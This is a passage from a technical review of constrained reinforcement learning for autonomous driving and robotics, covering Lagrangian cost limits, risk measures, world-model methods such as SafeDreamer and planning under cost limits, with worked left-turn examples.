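These formulas apply while $\lambda + \mu\Delta$ is at least zero; otherwise the rule sets $\lambda$ to zero. The weight $\mu$ never decreases during training. In the left turn, the squared term makes mixing the two choices better than always making the same one. With $\lambda$ at 200 and $\mu$ at 1,000, the best policy goes at once 76 percent of the time. The update then raises $\lambda$ to 210.5, and the best policy goes at once 21 percent of the time, as required. Stooke and colleagues show that a squared penalty damps oscillations much as their proportional term does, but also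 introduces a term that can counteract the damping.

### What driving researchers count as cost

The choice of cost affects behaviour as much as the limit does. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained policies in MetaDrive with a cost of 1 for hitting a vehicle, cone or roadblock and the same cost for leaving the lane, so leaving the lane counted as no worse than a collision. One method they compared produced policies that often left the lane to avoid other vehicles and completed only 52 percent of sharp left turns.

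A cost based only on contact gives the car nothing to learn from until a collision happens. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns a cost to predicted collisions. It projects every vehicle forward using hand-written equations of motion rather than a learned world model, assuming that the other vehicles keep their speed and rate of turn. The software enlarges each vehicle's outline and adds a cost for every future moment at which the car's outline overlaps another. The cost rises with the car's speed, so the car can reduce it by slowing down well before any contact. In left turns at a junction without traffic lights, adding this cost and its limit to a basic method lowered the average speed from 12.3 to 11.0 metres per second and the collision rate from 20.4 to 13.2 percent.

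Other costs cover behaviour that only makes a crash more likely. Hu and colleagues classify a state as unsafe using rules for speed, heading and time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present motion. Huang and colleagues, in a racing game, assign a cost of 1 to every step in which a wheel skids. Limiting this cost encourages gentle cornering, but the cost does not count collisions with other cars.

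Adding different dangers into one cost requires scaling them carefully. If a collision costs 1 and so does every step with less than two seconds to collision, then one second of such driving, at ten steps a second, costs as much as ten collisions. A combined limit also lets a policy collide more if it speeds less. A CMDP can avoid this by giving each danger its own cost, limit and multiplier, though each multiplier then needs tuning.

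### Safe on average, dangerous on some trips

Suppose one drive in twenty reaches a junction where a bus hides the far lane, and the policy turns there with a collision probability of 0.1. If the other nineteen drives carry no risk, the average collision probability per drive is 0.005 and the policy meets the limit.

Measurements on a robot task show the same effect. *Saute RL* reports the costs during training for Car Goal, a Safety Gym task in which a small wheeled robot drives to a series of targets. The percentiles show how bad the worst attempts were, since one attempt in a hundred had a cost at or above the 99th percentile.

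| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Conditional value at risk | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Saute RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID control had a lower mean than the ordinary Lagrangian method but a worse 99th percentile. The method that limits conditional value at risk, a measure of the worst outcomes, had a mean of only 1.0, yet its worst attempts still reached 39. Saute RL adds the unused part of the cost allowance to the state and changes the reward once the allowance is gone. It aims to keep the total within the limit on every attempt:

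$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t \le d\Big) = 1$$

### Stricter limits

One way to stop safe drives from offsetting dangerous ones is to apply the limit at every state. Let $Q_C^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected total cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The requirement becomes:

$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) \le d \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a \text{ that the policy may take there}$$

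In the left turn, this rules out going at once, because that action's cost of 0.02 exceeds the 0.005 limit no matter how rarely the car takes it. The car now always waits, which removes the uncomfortable random choice but lowers the reward from 6.84 to 6.

Leng and colleagues set a limit of 0.05 on the estimated cost of an action. A Lagrangian policy proposes an acceleration and a steering angle, and two cost critics estimate the resulting cost. If the higher estimate exceeds the limit, the software adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps until the estimate falls within it. In 500 simulated left turns per method, a policy with a safety penalty in its reward collided in 17.6 percent, a standard Lagrangian policy in 17.4 percent, and the new system in 2.8 percent.

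Most of that improvement came from a better network for interpreting traffic. The collision rate was 4.8 percent with the new network and no safety mechanism, and 13.2 percent with the safety mechanism and the old network. The limit helped with either network, but it depends on a critic that recognises danger, and the software executes the last adjusted action even if 50 steps of adjustment were not enough. A collision in one of every 36 left turns is also far too many for road use.

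Hu and colleagues combine an ordinary limit on expected cost with a short-term constraint. A validation network $B$ examines a sequence of states over the next five steps, $\tau$, and the policy must satisfy:

$$J_C(\pi) \le d \quad \text{and} \quad B(\tau) \le 0$$

The network learns to output a positive number when any of those states is unsafe. Each condition has its own multiplier. On unfamiliar MetaDrive maps, the combined method reached its destination in 91 percent of trips, with an average cost of 1.3. Of two methods with only the expected-cost limit, one reached it in 63 percent of trips with a cost of 2.6, and the other in 27 percent with a cost of 1.6. An unconstrained policy reached it in 71 percent, with a cost of 15.3. The multipliers act only during training, so the short-term condition does not block an unsafe action on the road.

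Some systems do block actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calculates the distance the car needs to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared and an eighth of a second to react, the car needs 9.6 metres to stop. The software rejects any manoeuvre that breaks its distance rules and takes the best remaining one. This system, too, has no learned world model.

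Yan and colleagues' system, which uses fixed rules to reject actions, had no collisions in tests of ordinary two-lane traffic and motorway entrances and exits. A Lagrangian method avoided collisions in 97 percent of two-lane drives, 57 percent of drives at entrances and 40 percent at exits. When other vehicles forced their way into the car's lane in two-lane traffic, the rule-based system avoided collisions in 93 percent of drives and the Lagrangian method in 38 percent. Fixed rules for rejecting actions depend on accurate assumptions about other drivers. The tests were easier than highway driving because the software read exact positions from the simulator and the car never exceeded 36 km/h.

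Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst drives instead of all drives. Chu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Safety in Autonomous Driving*, build it into a driving system that has a learned world model. For a total cost $C$ that varies continuously, and a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of worst cases, the constraint is:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big] \le d$$

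Here $F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the cost that only a fraction $\alpha$ of drives exceed. To estimate the left side, Chu and colleagues assume that the total cost follows a bell curve with mean $Q_C$ and variance $V_C$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx Q_C + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C}$$

The symbols $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ stand for the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve.

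Collisions fit the bell-curve assumption poorly, because a drive either has one or does not. If the collision probability is 0.005, half of the worst 1 percent of drives end in a collision, so the true CVaR is 0.5, but the bell-curve formula gives 0.19. For an all-or-nothing cost, CVaR is the collision probability divided by $\alpha$, as long as that probability is below $\alpha$. Limiting CVaR then only sets a tighter limit on the average cost. CVaR is more useful when costs differ in size, for example when the cost of a crash depends on its speed.

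The remaining option is to keep the ordinary constraint and set the limit close to zero:

$$J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad d \approx 0$$

If every collision has a cost of at least 1 and there is no discounting, the share of drives with a collision cannot exceed $d$, so a very low limit allows few dangerous exceptions. But some traffic risk is unavoidable. In the left turn, even waiting has a collision probability of 0.001, so no policy can meet a limit below that. With such a limit, gradient ascent would keep raising $\lambda$ until the reward hardly affected the policy.

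It is also hard to verify that a policy meets a very low limit. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the collision probability per turn is below one in a million takes about three million turns without a collision. Huang and colleagues note that existing Lagrangian methods often exceed a limit near zero or meet it without completing the task, which they attribute to errors in the critic's estimates.

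### The case for a fixed penalty

Some researchers choose the penalty multiplier themselves instead of using a Lagrangian method to search for it. A fixed multiplier cannot oscillate, and the designer has no update rule to tune. Driving results give this approach some support. In Leng and colleagues' left turns, the penalty in the reward did about as well as the Lagrangian method, and Yan and colleagues' system combines its blocking rules with a fixed penalty of 320 for a collision at entrances and exits. The method that often left its lane in Hu and colleagues' tests also uses a fixed multiplier. On mixed routes, it completed 73 percent of trips with an average cost of 4.3, while one of the Lagrangian methods completed 74 percent with an average cost of 9.2.

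In the left-turn example, a fixed penalty controls the collision rate poorly. A penalty of 200 makes always going the best policy, with four times the permitted risk, and a penalty of 220 makes always waiting the best. No fixed penalty makes the 21 percent mixture the only best policy, because at 210.5 every mixture is equally good. The right penalty also changes with the traffic. If going at once had a collision probability of only 0.01, a penalty of 220 would make always going the best policy, at twice the permitted risk. A constrained method would raise the penalty to 444 and let the car go 44 percent of the time.

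A fixed penalty works better when it applies only to the excess over the limit:

$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Any $\kappa$ above 210.5 then gives the 21 percent mixture, so the designer can choose a large value without knowing the exact threshold. The method still needs a stated limit and a separate measurement of cost, so it is a way of solving the constrained problem rather than an alternative to it.

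## Training a policy on imagined drives under a cost limit

To set the Lagrange multiplier, a training algorithm needs an estimate of how much cost the current policy causes. Without a world model, it gets this estimate by running the policy in a simulator or on a road and letting the car crash. With a world model, it can estimate the cost from imagined rollouts instead. The simplest way to combine a Lagrange multiplier with a world model uses the model only during training, and the finished policy drives without planning.

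### The constrained problem inside a learned model

The constrained Markov decision process keeps its form, but the expected totals now come from the model:

$$\max_\pi J_R^\phi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C^\phi(\pi) \le d$$

$$J_C^\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 \sim \mu,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\; s_{t+1} \sim P_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

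The reward total $J_R^\phi$ has the same definition with $r$ in place of $c$. A world model $P_\phi$, with learned weights $\phi$, replaces the unknown probabilities $P$ with which real traffic determines the next state. This is the only formal change, so the starting situations still follow their real distribution $\mu$, and the reward, cost and limit stay the same. Jayant and Bhatnagar wrote the problem this way in 2022 in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, and Huang and colleagues use the same form for SafeDreamer.

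SafeDreamer makes three more substitutions. It takes the cost from the learned cost head, starts rollouts from moments in stored drives instead of the beginning of a drive, and replaces everything after the 15th step with a critic's estimate.

A policy can meet the collision limit in the world model but exceed it on the road. In the left turn with a limit of 0.005, turning immediately had a real collision probability of 0.02. If the model overestimates how often drivers in the van's position brake, it might predict a probability of only 0.002. The best policy in the model is then to always turn immediately, which on the road causes collisions four times as often as the limit allows.

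### What earlier methods lacked

Jayant and Bhatnagar's method, MBPPO-Lag, trains a Lagrangian policy on rollouts from an ensemble of networks. In Safety Gym, it needed about a quarter to a third as much experience as the same Lagrangian method without a model and caused about 60 percent fewer violations during training.

MBPPO-Lag keeps its rollouts short because prediction errors accumulate, but Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that short rollouts underestimate cost. If the cost of a 1,000-step drive is spread evenly and a rollout covers 100 steps, a policy with ten times the permitted cost would appear to be exactly at the limit. Jayant and Bhatnagar compensate with a setting that the designer has to choose. MBPPO-Lag also cannot learn directly from camera images. In tests by Huang and colleagues, its reward stopped rising once the cost had become fairly low.

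*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced Safe SLAC, which learns from camera images. It compresses the images into a latent state and trains its model to predict cost as well as reward. Its policy and critics learn from stored real experience, and it uses the model only to interpret the images, never to generate imagined rollouts.

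Safe SLAC saves computation by leaving out the rollouts. It trained for a million steps on one task in 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA, an earlier Dreamer-based method that accounts for uncertainty about the model. However, on a harder task Safe SLAC needed about 40 percent more real experience to reach LAMBDA's reward.

Hogewind and colleagues also found that setting the multiplier from the cost critic's biased estimates prevented the robots from learning safe behaviour, so the researchers used the real total cost of each training episode instead. The policies met the usual Safety Gym cost limit of 25 in nearly all of the six tasks, with three runs per task. The exception was a four-legged robot, whose cost ended slightly over the limit. Tripling the speed of the multiplier updates made it much safer but reduced its reward.

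### SafeDreamer's training loop

SafeDreamer has a variant called BSRP-Lag, for "background safety-reward planning" with a Lagrangian method. "Background" means that the world model generates rollouts for training, not for choosing actions on the road. A random policy collects the first data, and the algorithm then repeats seven steps:

1. Collect experience. The current policy acts in the simulator for one episode, and the software stores the images, actions, rewards and costs.
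2. Fit the world model. The software draws 64 stored sequences of 16 steps each and adjusts the model to reduce its loss.
3. Imagine. The encoder turns each of these 1,024 recorded moments into a latent state, and the policy acts inside the model for 15 steps from each one.
4. Estimate the total reward and total cost from every imagined state, using a formula called the λ-return.
5. Update the reward critic and the cost critic so that their outputs move towards these estimates.
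6. Update the policy to earn more reward with less cost above the limit.
7. Update the Lagrange multiplier.

One pass through the third step turns less than two minutes of recordings into about 15,000 imagined time steps, or about 25 minutes of driving at ten time steps a second.

### Estimating cost beyond the rollout

The λ-return combines costs predicted within the rollout with the critic's estimates of what comes later. Its λ is a fixed mixing weight and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier. Calling the weight $w$ avoids confusion. For cost, the formula works backwards from the end of the rollout, at step $H$:

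$$\hat C_H = V_C(s_H), \qquad \hat C_t = c_t + \gamma\big[(1-w)\,V_C(s_{t+1}) + w\,\hat C_{t+1}\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost head's prediction and $V_C$ is the cost critic. The estimate uses one predicted cost and then the critic when $w$ is 0, and adds up all the predicted costs and uses the critic only at the end when $w$ is 1. Huang and colleagues set $w$ to 0.95 for both reward and cost.

Suppose a three-state rollout begins as the car starts its turn and ends with the car across the van's lane. The cost head predicts no cost for the first two states. The critic predicts a remaining total cost of 0.1 in the second state and 0.4 in the third. Ignoring the discount, the estimate for the second state is 0.4, and for the first it is $0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.385$. The critic therefore learns that starting the turn is dangerous, although the rollout contains no collision.

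The cost critic learns such targets in the symlog and two-hot form described earlier. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\mathrm{twohot}(\mathrm{symlog}(\hat C_t))\big)^{\top} \ln p_\psi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

where $\psi$ stands for the critic's weights and $p_\psi$ for its output probabilities. The stop-gradient keeps the target fixed, so the critic cannot reduce its loss by moving the target towards its current output.

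Each target includes the critic's own later estimates, so information about a danger spreads backwards from one rollout to the next. A van seven seconds away is 70 steps away, so this information must pass through about five 15-step rollouts to reach the decision to turn. Errors spread in the same way. With 15 steps and $w$ at 0.95, roughly half the weight in the first estimate is on the critic's output at the last step, where the model's prediction is also least reliable.

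### Updating the policy and the multiplier

The policy update maximises

$$\sum_t \Big[\hat R_t + \eta\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) - \Psi(\hat C_t)\Big]$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the λ-return for reward. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how varied the policy's actions are, and its small weight $\eta$ keeps the policy trying alternatives. $\Psi$ is the augmented Lagrangian penalty described earlier, with the excess now equal to $\hat C_t - d$. The same excess updates the multiplier.

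BSRP-Lag calculates this excess from imagined costs, whereas Safe SLAC uses real ones. If the model and critic predict half the true cost, the multiplier stops rising when the real cost is still twice the limit. The first step of the loop partly corrects this error by adding the policy's real violations to the stored data, which the model learns from. This correction depends on a simulator in which violations do no harm, and it stops when training ends.

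In SafeDreamer, Huang and colleagues got closer to zero cost by comparing the limit with the sum of the cost returns over the 15 steps instead of their average. The sum is 15 times the average, so a stated limit of 2 works like a limit of about 0.13 on the average return. It does not guarantee at most two violations per drive. BSRP-Lag could also learn with a limit of zero on some tasks, but it needed more data.

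### Results in Safety-Gymnasium

In a 2024 conference paper, Huang and colleagues compared the methods on five camera-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. The robots had to reach targets, push a box or press buttons. Each method trained for 2 million steps, with five runs per task. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3 percent less cost.

The comparison favoured methods built for strict cost limits, because Huang and colleagues lowered the limit for LAMBDA and Safe SLAC from the usual 25 to 2 to match SafeDreamer's. The result therefore shows that SafeDreamer copes much better with a strict limit, which driving requires. But the hazards in the tasks are mostly stationary, so a robot that stops is usually safe, unlike a car that stops in the middle of a junction.

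### Learning from information the car will not have

A camera-based policy can train in a simulator that tracks the position of every object hidden from the camera. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends SafeDreamer to use this privileged information. Like Raw2Drive, it trains two world models, one on camera images and one on exact simulator data such as the positions of hazards. It also trains the camera model's latent state to match a richer one computed from both sources.

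During imagination, the two models run side by side for 15 steps. The policy chooses each action from the camera model's state alone, and both models then predict its result. The critics receive both states, so they can assign a high cost to a turn that leads towards a hidden motorcycle. After training, the robot keeps only the camera model and the policy.

On three tasks with legged robots from a benchmark called Guard, the average results were:

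| Method | Reward | Cost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 4.52 | 4.24 | 15.0 hours |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 | 19.1 hours |

The reward rose by 136 percent and training took 28 percent longer, but the cost did not fall. Most of the gain came from one task, in which a four-legged robot avoids stationary hazards. The reward on that task rose from 2.5 to 14.2.

In three runs on each of five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, PIGDreamer earned more reward than SafeDreamer overall but not on the button task. That task has moving obstacles, which makes it more like traffic than a field of stationary hazards is. Even a policy that received the privileged information directly did no better there. *PIGDreamer* also reports inconsistent safety results for the button task, with an average cost of 12.5 in one comparison and 2.0 in another, against a limit of 2.

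The paper also claims to prove that critics without privileged information underestimate danger. Its proof shows that a decision-maker who sees the true state can achieve a total at least as high as one who has to guess it. This is convincing for reward, because someone who can see behind the bus can wait only when a motorcycle is there. But applying the same mathematics to cost means choosing the most dangerous action in every state, so the proof doesn't establish the claim for a policy that tries to keep cost low, though the claim may well be true.

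When the matching of latent states was removed, PIGDreamer did only slightly better than a version with no privileged information. This suggests that the policy benefited mainly from learning to infer hidden facts from camera images, such as where a hazard was before it left the picture, and less from the critics. The policy still can't infer the presence of a motorcycle if the images give no sign of it.

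### Starting from recorded data

SafeDreamer begins with random actions, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, instead trained a world model and policy on recordings before letting the policy act. Their method changes SafeDreamer in three ways:

- A separate value network learns from the actions in the recordings, which limits the tendency to overrate actions that the data barely cover.
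- Another network estimates the probability that the policy will stay safe from a given state. When the probability is high, training emphasises reward, and when it is low, training emphasises reducing cost.
- During later practice, the software freezes the original policy and trains a new one beside it. Both propose an action, and the software picks between them at random, favouring the one with the better balance of predicted reward and cost.

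For each of five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the recordings contained equal numbers of drives by a safe, an unsafe and a random policy, 600 in all. After training on recordings alone, FOSP had an average cost of 7.6 across the tasks. After another 500,000 steps of practice, its cost was 0.54 and its reward 16.6. SafeDreamer, trained in the same two stages, ended with a cost of 1.01 and a reward of 12.5.

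Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with a real robot arm that had to reach a target past obstacles missing from its recordings. In 20 tests on each of three tasks, the arm hit an obstacle 50 to 60 percent of the time before practice and 20 to 30 percent afterwards. However, the practice took place in the situations where the policy was unsafe. This is acceptable for a robot arm that might bump into a box, but not for a car learning about cyclists on a public road.

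The policy's behavior also depended on the mix of safe and unsafe drives in the recordings. Mostly safe drives produced an aggressive policy with high reward and frequent violations, while mostly unsafe drives made it too cautious. Cao and colleagues attribute both problems to the world model, which predicts costs poorly when its training data include too few drives of one kind. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain a much larger share of safe drives than any mixture they tested, which is the kind of imbalance that produced aggressive policies.

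### Robots that follow written instructions

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies imagined training to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its world model generates video of the predicted results of a proposed sequence of movements. One network detects from the video whether the task has succeeded, and a safety head estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

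SafeDojo trains its policy without critics. For each scene, the policy proposes 16 sequences, and training favours those with more reward and less cost than the group's average. The cost of a sequence is the mean of its 16 highest predicted contact probabilities. A Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit of 0.2 on the average cost. Without a cost critic, harm that would occur after the imagined video ends has no effect on training.

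The safety head learned from simulated recordings, half of which included collisions. In simulated tasks with obstacle layouts like those in training, SafeDojo completed 53.25 percent of attempts without touching an obstacle, compared with 45.00 percent for SafeVLA, a constrained method without a world model. With unfamiliar layouts, the two methods performed almost equally, at 49.62 and 49.50 percent. On real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 70 percent of attempts safely and SafeVLA 36 percent, but there were only ten attempts per task.

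At the stage of training selected for use, the policy's average predicted cost inside the model was 0.101, about half the limit. Yet in simulated tests with familiar layouts, the robot touched an obstacle in about 27 percent of attempts. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that staying under the limit on predicted cost does not establish that the policy meets the real limit.

Predicting further ahead also helped little. On one task, a safety head that used the current scene and the proposed movements gave a safe success rate of 48 percent. Adding the predicted future raised the rate only to 50 percent, and using the predicted future alone lowered it to 36 percent. The paper suggests that accumulated errors in the generated video made the cost estimates noisier.

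### Speed on the road and the missing check

A policy trained on imagined drives is fast to use because, for each new camera frame, the car only updates its latent state and runs the policy network once. The planning version of SafeDreamer simulates 500 candidate sequences of 15 steps and refines them six times, which takes about 45,000 imagined steps per decision. Huang and colleagues developed BSRP-Lag because planning was too slow for some real-time uses. Training in advance can also find behaviour that a brief search misses. In the box-pushing task, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly, while the planning versions had difficulty finding this technique.

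The policy acts quickly, but nothing checks an action against the cost limit when the car takes it. The multiplier and the cost critic shape the policy only during training. If a lorry blocks the junction at an angle that never occurred in training, the policy still outputs a steering command, even when a new rollout would have predicted a collision. In the button task with moving obstacles, a version that planned ahead earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, possibly because it could predict the obstacles' movements as they happened.

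A fixed policy also makes the limit harder to change. An operator who wants to lower the permitted collision probability near a school from 0.005 to 0.001 has to retrain the policy, unless it was trained from the start to take the limit as an input.

Keeping the cost critic on board would be a partial remedy and add little computation. The car could evaluate it once per proposed action and slow down when the predicted cost is too high, much as Leng and colleagues' system adjusts actions during left turns. But the critic learned from the same imagined rollouts as the policy, so it is likely to miss the same dangers.

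## Choosing each action by planning ahead under a cost limit

A car can also use its world model while it drives. Before each action, the software simulates many short sequences of actions, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, and executes the first action of the best remaining sequence. It repeats the search a tenth of a second later, when a new camera frame arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control. The car never carries out most of each plan, but simulating the later steps lets the software predict the consequences of the first.

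Unlike a trained policy, a planner checks each action against the cost limit, and an operator can change that limit without retraining anything.

### Searching by repeated sampling

A plan with 15 steps, each with a steering and an acceleration value, consists of 30 numbers, so the software cannot try every combination. The cross-entropy method narrows the search by repeatedly drawing random plans, keeping the best few, and drawing the next plans from the region around them. *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) adds a limit on expected cost. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combines such a search with an ensemble of learned models and accounts for the uncertainty in the ensemble's predictions.

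SafeDreamer's version is called online safety-reward planning (OSRP). For each decision, it works as follows:

1. Start with a normal distribution, defined by a mean and a spread, for each of the next 15 actions.
2. Draw 500 action sequences from these distributions. When the robot receives measurements instead of images, add 25 sequences from a policy trained only for reward, which speeds up the search.
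3. Run every sequence through the world model. The predicted rewards and the reward critic give its return, and the cost head gives its cost.
4. Keep the sequences whose cost passes the safety test.
5. Rank these by return and select the best ones, called elites.
6. Set each mean and spread to match the elites, and return to the second step.
7. After six rounds, draw one sequence from the final distributions and execute its first action.

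In a small example of one round, a car is rolling towards the junction, and the planner has drawn five sequences and must select two elites. A sequence passes if its predicted cost over 15 steps is below 0.03.

| Sequence | First acceleration (m/s²) | Predicted return | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.080 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.041 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.020 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
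| E | −1.0 | 0.80 | 0.001 |

A and B have the highest returns but fail the test. C and D are the best of the rest, so the next round draws its first accelerations from a distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

OSRP tests the sampled sequences but then executes a new draw that it has not tested. Averaging the elites can also produce an unsafe plan. If half of them pass a stopped car on the left and half on the right, their average drives into it. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) used a safer rule for the sampling planners in a comparison. They executed the average plan only if its own rollout passed the test, and otherwise executed the best sampled sequence.

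OSRP also runs only one rollout per sequence in each round, although the world model is random. In the earlier left turn, going at once had a collision probability of 0.02, four times the limit. About 98 of every 100 sequences in which the car goes at once would show no collision, pass the test and rank above waiting. Distinguishing a risk of 0.02 from one of 0.005 would take several hundred rollouts per sequence. The problem is small in Safety-Gymnasium, where most hazards stand still, but in traffic much of the risk comes from other drivers' choices.

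### When too few sequences are safe

If fewer sequences pass the cost test than a minimum set by the designer, OSRP ignores reward and takes the sequences with the lowest predicted cost as elites. This can happen when a child runs into the road, for example. In the version of the method in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the minimum is the number of elites. If the test in the example had required a cost below 0.003, only E would have passed. The planner would have kept E and D, and the next mean would have been −0.5, which is gentle braking.

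The fallback always gives the car an action, but the cost limit no longer holds while the fallback is in use. Younger's experiments suggest that most of the harm happens then. They used a small robot in two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with world models trained on recorded data. Each plan had to satisfy a condition on the predicted distance to the nearest hazard, rather than a limit on total cost. When a plan met the condition, about one step in 2,000 was followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with about one in 30 when the plan failed it. Between 93 and 98 percent of each planner's violations came after a plan that failed the condition.

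A failed test is therefore a useful warning, and Younger proposes using it to trigger a separate emergency controller. For a car, this controller could be a fixed rule for braking in its lane. But when a sampling planner finds no safe sequence of actions, either none exists or the planner has sampled too few to find one, and the failed test doesn't show which.

Younger's own planner addresses this by starting from a sampled plan and repeatedly improving it. At each step, it approximates the world model as linear near the current plan and solves the simpler problem. It can then report that no safe plan seems to exist nearby. In the main comparison, 21 percent of its episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25 percent for two sampling planners with the same computing time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Younger pooled the results from all six world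 models.

The preference for safe sequences can also stop a car completely. If a lorry blocks the lane, a car that must avoid obstacles and stay in its lane can satisfy both rules by waiting forever. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) built a simple two-dimensional version of this conflict. The constrained cross-entropy method broke neither rule in 20 runs but never reached the goal.

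An alternative, TierCEM, ranks the requirements and filters the action sequences by each one in turn. If a filter would remove every remaining sequence, the planner keeps those that come closest to meeting that requirement, and the earlier requirements still hold. With progress ranked first, obstacle avoidance second and lane keeping third, TierCEM left the lane in all 20 runs but reached the goal each time without hitting the obstacle.

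The order is risky for a car because progress had to come before obstacle avoidance. If a lorry blocked the whole road, a planner with that order would favour moving towards it over stopping. The results were also more mixed with a learned world model. In a task where a disc pushes a block past an obstacle, the disc was inside the forbidden area 10.4 percent of the time under TierCEM and 0.4 percent under the constrained cross-entropy method, though the latter left the block almost twice as far from its goal. For driving, a safer design might keep collision avoidance first and let only lesser rules, such as not crossing lane markings, give way to progress.

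### Why the limit was 2 and not zero

The cost limit $d$ applies to a whole episode, but OSRP predicts only the next 15 steps. The safety test therefore scales the prediction up:

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat c_{t+k} < d$$

Here $\hat c$ is the cost head's output, $H$ is the planning horizon and $L$ is the episode length. With a limit of 2, a 1,000-step episode and a horizon of 15, a sequence passes only if its predicted cost, ignoring discounting, is below $2 \times 15/1000 = 0.03$, an average of 0.002 per step.

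Suppose the cost head outputs 0.002 per step even in a completely safe state. Every sequence then has a predicted cost of at least 0.03, and the planner rejects them all. It ranks them by cost instead, but the costs are nearly equal, so the robot's actions depend on small errors in the cost head. Discounting with $\gamma$ at 0.997 raises the output at which this happens only slightly, to 0.00204. With a limit of zero, any positive output would make the planner reject every sequence, which is why Huang and colleagues chose a limit of 2 for tasks with camera input.

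On real roads, the margin would be far smaller. A ten-kilometre trip at 50 km/h lasts 7,200 steps. If the limit were set at the average American rate of one police-reported crash in 80,000 such trips, a sequence would pass only with a predicted cost below 0.000000026. The cost head would have to output less than two billionths per step in safe traffic, and distinguishably more in slightly more dangerous traffic. This kind of planner can reject plainly dangerous manoeuvres, but it cannot enforce a human-level crash rate through the test alone.

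A very strict test can make a robot less safe. Younger varied the distance that plans had to keep from hazards. In the task with fewer obstacles, raising this distance from zero to 0.5 metres lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 57 to 7 percent. In the crowded task, the share fell from 37 to 13 percent at 0.2 metres, then rose to 43 percent at 0.5 metres, where the planner found no safe plan nearby on 26 percent of steps.

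### Braking distance and the planning horizon

A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 62.5 metres to stop. OSRP's 15 steps of 0.1 seconds cover only 1.5 seconds.

Suppose a stationary lorry is 70 metres ahead. At constant speed, the car travels 37.5 metres in an imagined rollout, so no action sequence reaches the lorry. Every sequence has a predicted cost of zero, and the planner ranks highest the ones that keep up speed. Rollouts first show a collision when the lorry is about 37.5 metres away. Even with full braking from there, the car would hit it at 15.8 metres per second, or 57 km/h.

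A planner can struggle to stay safe even with a perfect world model. Huang and colleagues tested one that used the real simulator instead of a learned model, with the same horizon and number of rounds but only 150 sequences. It struggled to stay safe in the button task, where obstacles move. They attribute this to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic.

The obvious remedy is to plan further ahead. Covering 5 seconds takes 50 steps, so the planner must choose 100 numbers instead of 30, and prediction errors have longer to accumulate. In Younger's tests, planners with horizons of 20 and 30 steps had fewer violations than those with 10, but each horizon had its own world model, so differences between the models may explain part of the improvement.

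Another option is to hold each action for longer. SafeDreamer repeats every action for four simulator steps. If a car held each action for 0.4 seconds, a plan of 15 actions would cover 6 seconds, which is long enough to include the whole stop. But at 25 metres per second, the car would travel 10 metres between decisions.

A cost critic extends the view without extra steps by estimating the cost that remains at the end of the rollout:

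$$\hat J_C = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat c_{t+k} + \gamma^H V_C(s_{t+H})$$

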